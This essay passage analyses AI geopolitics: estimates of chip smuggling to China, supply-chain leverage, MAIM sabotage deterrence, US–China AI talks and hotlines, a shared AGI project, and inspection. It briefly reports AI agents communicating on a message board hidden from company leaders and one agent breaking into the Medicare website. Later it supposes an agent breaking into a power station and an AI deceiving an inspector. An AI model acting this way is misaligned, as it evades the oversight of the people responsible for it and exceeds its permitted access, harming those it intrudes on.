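- Indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents left legitimate supply chains. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. Epoch allowed for false or exaggerated allegations and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000.
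- Reporters have found dozens of dealers selling banned chips inside China, where this is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, and got 700,000.

It is somewhat reassuring that the results are close, but both rest on guesses about sales that nobody saw.

Epoch's median estimate is that smuggling increased China's AI compute by about half. The controls therefore failed to stop many chips, but they still cost China a lot, because smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. The world's AI compute increases about 3.3-fold a year, so to keep smuggled chips at the same share of the total, smugglers would have had to bring in around 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, three times as many as in 2025. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal and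 not included in Epoch's estimate, though Washington could probably stop much of this renting in a crisis.

### What other countries can bargain with

Countries that depend on American AI learned in 2026 how easily they could lose it. According to Leicht, Anthropic first shared Mythos only with American organisations, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to include others. Later, in a dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration used export controls that in effect cut off Claude Fable 5 worldwide. To prevent such a cutoff, a country needs to control something that the United States would not want to lose.

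| What the leader needs | Who has it | How the leader could stop needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print advanced chips | Netherlands | Develop its own |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Build memory factories at home |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan | Move production to plants such as TSMC's in Arizona |
| Rare earths and other minerals | China | Open mines and refineries elsewhere |
| Skilled manufacturing | Germany, Italy, Japan | Automate factories at home |
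| Sites and electricity for data centres | Many countries | Build more power stations |

Countries that supply the AI industry have more leverage than countries that buy from it. A boycott of American AI weakens with every country that doesn't join. But AI chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories, so the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan could disrupt production alone.

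An embargo of this kind would slow the leader's growth without reversing its lead. If its compute was growing 3.3-fold a year and deliveries stopped for a year, the leader would end up with about 30% of the chips it had expected. It would still have all its existing chips and the AI workers running on them. An embargo on chip-making machines would take even longer to work, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already own.

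Governments may also be afraid to use such power against a protector. Taiwan relies on American weapons, South Korea hosts American troops, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. China is freer to act. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare-earth exports, and within weeks it agreed a one-year truce with the United States, which also suspended some of its own export restrictions. The two countries were still discussing American complaints about shortages in September 2026, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom.

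Davidson points out that factories and raw materials are spread across the world. This is encouraging for these countries, because even a country with unlimited AI labour would have to deal with them. Leicht calls such positions bottlenecks and advises countries to expand and defend them. He worries that countries will neglect their bottlenecks and build second-rate AI of their own instead.

He describes a trap in which a government tells its officials, and later its companies, to buy domestic AI. The companies then have worse tools than their foreign competitors and lose customers, so the government has to protect them too, and then their suppliers. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world and could rejoin it on better terms. A country that shut itself off from AI would be growing more slowly than the rest of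 the world, so every year of protection would make it harder to return. Its people might live well by today's standards and still have no influence over countries that were far richer and better armed.

Leicht proposes that such countries host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to the models that run there. The United States would find it hard to break the deal because it would lose working chips. This gives the host some security, but less than it seems to, because an American company could keep control of the software and future chips might lock themselves if seized. He admits that his strategy means accepting deep dependence on the United States and, for a time, "geopolitical submission".

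Leicht's argument assumes that AI keeps improving quickly and that the newest models are worth much more than those a few months older. If either assumption is false, a country that waited and copied would lose little. If both are true, he and Davidson may each be right about a different period. A chip factory takes years to build, so the leader would still need its suppliers during the first years of its lead. Eventually it could replace them, with AI designing its machines and robots building its factories. Leicht himself says that none of these advantages is permanent.

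Suppliers should therefore ask for something that will outlast their bargaining power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold chip-making components until the leader shared its model's parameters. The leader could not easily take the parameters back, although they would gradually become outdated.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

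A country with little to sell might threaten to break the leader's AI. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers can already threaten each other this way. They reason that a rival seeking dominance through AI puts everyone at risk if it loses control of the AI, and can impose its will on everyone else if it keeps control. They conclude that other states would disable the project before it was finished, and that a state that expected this would not start one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

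The attacks they describe escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on AI developers. It could then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that it could bomb the data centre. The last step would be a wider conflict, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

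For any of this to work, the attacker has to recognise a dangerous project. That is harder than recognising a nuclear launch, because AI research becomes automated gradually, and it is hard to say what share AI must be leading before another country should attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors see the greatest danger in fully autonomous research, in which perhaps 10,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person, design their own successors. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026.

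They reply that spying on most AI companies is easy, since a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the workplace chat program Slack would be enough. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, which would show that an ordinary data centre was harmless. Spies could probably discover that a large project existed, but they would find it harder to judge how close it was to success, because even a company's leaders may not know what its agents are doing. OpenAI's leaders, for example, did not know about the message board that its agents were using in July. States could also mistake harmless activity for a threat. If a state watched 20 data centres, and each had a 5% chance of causing a false alarm in any year, the state would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

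The attacker also has to act at the right moment. Attacking early risks hitting a company that has done nothing dangerous, but waiting may give the AI time to help its owner build better defences. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI research might go ten times faster once it was fully automated. At that speed, the leader would make two and a half years of progress in the three months a rival might need to confirm its suspicions and decide what to do.

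Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that the threat can begin long before the AI exists, because huge data centres take years to build and satellites can see them. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike during construction. This is a good answer for a new desert compound built to win the race, but a weaker one for a company that already has more than a million chips serving customers, since it could move many of them to research within days without any construction.

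The gravest objection is that sabotage could start a war between nuclear powers. To reduce that risk, the proposal would have states tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which response, develop better cyberattacks so that they didn't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They would also agree to leave the data centres unfortified, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each remained exposed to the other. These steps would help, but limiting escalation conflicts with deterrence, because the gentlest attacks work best when the victim doesn't notice them, and unnoticed attacks don't deter anyone. Sabotage may also only delay a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes as its model Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

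Sabotage is an option for very few countries. The Netherlands could stop selling chip-making machines, but it would not bomb American data centres. Even China's threat would weaken once the United States was far ahead, because American AI agents would be finding and repairing the flaws that Chinese hackers relied on. Missiles would still work against data centres above ground, and China's nuclear weapons would make the United States hesitate to retaliate. But by then the AI workforce might be spread over dozens of sites in several countries, with the model's parameters stored in many more places, so an attack would have to be enormous. Sabotage is therefore more useful for preventing a lead than for ending one. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect the standoff created by such threats to last for decades, and they hope it will give states a reason to agree on inspections.

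### What the United States and China have agreed

Early talks between the United States and China about AI went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and complained about export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

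Mythos made the US and Chinese governments more willing to talk. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At the White House in September, they formalized the dialogue, which the Americans call the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and agreed to set up a separate channel for warning each other about AI incidents. InfoCom noted that the announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not settle which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

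In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He said the two presidents would take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen later that month (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). He had earlier raised other topics, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

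Both governments would be safer if they dealt with these problems, and neither would have to give up any AI to do so. A warning channel would be a modest but useful step. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and it helped them avoid misunderstandings though it removed no missiles. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power station by accident, a quick call could stop China from treating the break-in as an attack.

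Washington could use the planned US-China hotline to report an AI accident only if it knew about the accident. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and probably appoint technical staff. OpenAI took about 12 weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare website. With a delay like that, the victim might find the intruder long before receiving a warning through the hotline.

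Limits on AI itself are much further off. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September summit might have achieved close to the most that the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A much larger lead would not necessarily help, because a leader sure of winning would have little reason to accept limits, and the follower would have little to offer in return. The best time to agree on limits is while both sides think they might lose. A warning channel could survive a large lead more easily, since even a dominant country would not want to start a war by accident.

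### Building AI together

Countries could also share the most powerful AI instead of racing to own it. *AGI and World Government*, a note Forethought published as unfinished work, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI sets off an intelligence explosion and becomes so powerful that it is in effect a world government. Its internal rules would then matter as much as a constitution. The note argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a group of democracies to run the project, because if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

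Under the proposed rules, each country would have a fixed number of votes, because if votes depended on population, a country might create millions of digital citizens to gain more. Larger countries would have more votes than smaller ones, partly because the United States would not accept the same number of votes as a small state. The arrangement would expire after some years so that members could negotiate a better one with AI's help. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began in 1964 under temporary rules of this kind.

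This would make the project's leaders more accountable to its members but could leave everyone else with less protection. A coalition that included the United States, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would control nearly the whole chip supply chain, so no outsider could threaten to withhold an essential part. Forethought acknowledges that excluded countries might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack, so it recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their independence. The coalition could easily provide the benefits, but it is much harder to see what would make its promises credible, since it would be strong enough to break them.

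The United States would also have to want partners, and it has refused to share a lead before. British scientists helped build the atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. A country that joins an AI project should therefore insist on keeping a copy of each model on its own chips.

### What inspectors would have to check

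Any agreement to limit AI would need inspectors who could find out how many chips each side had, where the chips were and what they were used for. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary pause mainly because nobody could verify it, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

Counting chips is the easiest of the three tasks, but still difficult. The upper end of Epoch's confidence interval for the number of smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. The difference is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about three-quarters of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An agreement that could miss that many would not reassure anyone. Inspectors would do better than Epoch because they could visit data centres instead of relying on court papers and reporters. A site with 100,000 H100s also uses well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. Chips scattered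 among hundreds of small buyers would be much harder to find.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes several ways to track chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists. Every sale and transfer would need a licence, and sealed cameras would confirm that the chips had not moved. A chip could also estimate its position from the time signals take to reach it from known places. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to show which country the chip is in.

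Inspectors would find it hardest to learn what the chips are doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and design a new model in the afternoon. An inspector who read the code might find out but would also learn the company's secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest sending in an AI inspector that reads everything and reports only whether the site is keeping to the agreement. Both countries would have to trust it, so each would need to examine it thoroughly and check that the other had not altered it.

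An AI inspector would also become less reliable as the leading country pulled ahead, since a country with much better AI might know how to deceive it. Electricity meters, cameras and chip counts would be harder to fool, so an agreement meant to keep working when one country is far ahead should rely mainly on them. But they measure only the size of an AI workforce, and a country with better models could get more work out of the same number of chips without breaking the agreement.
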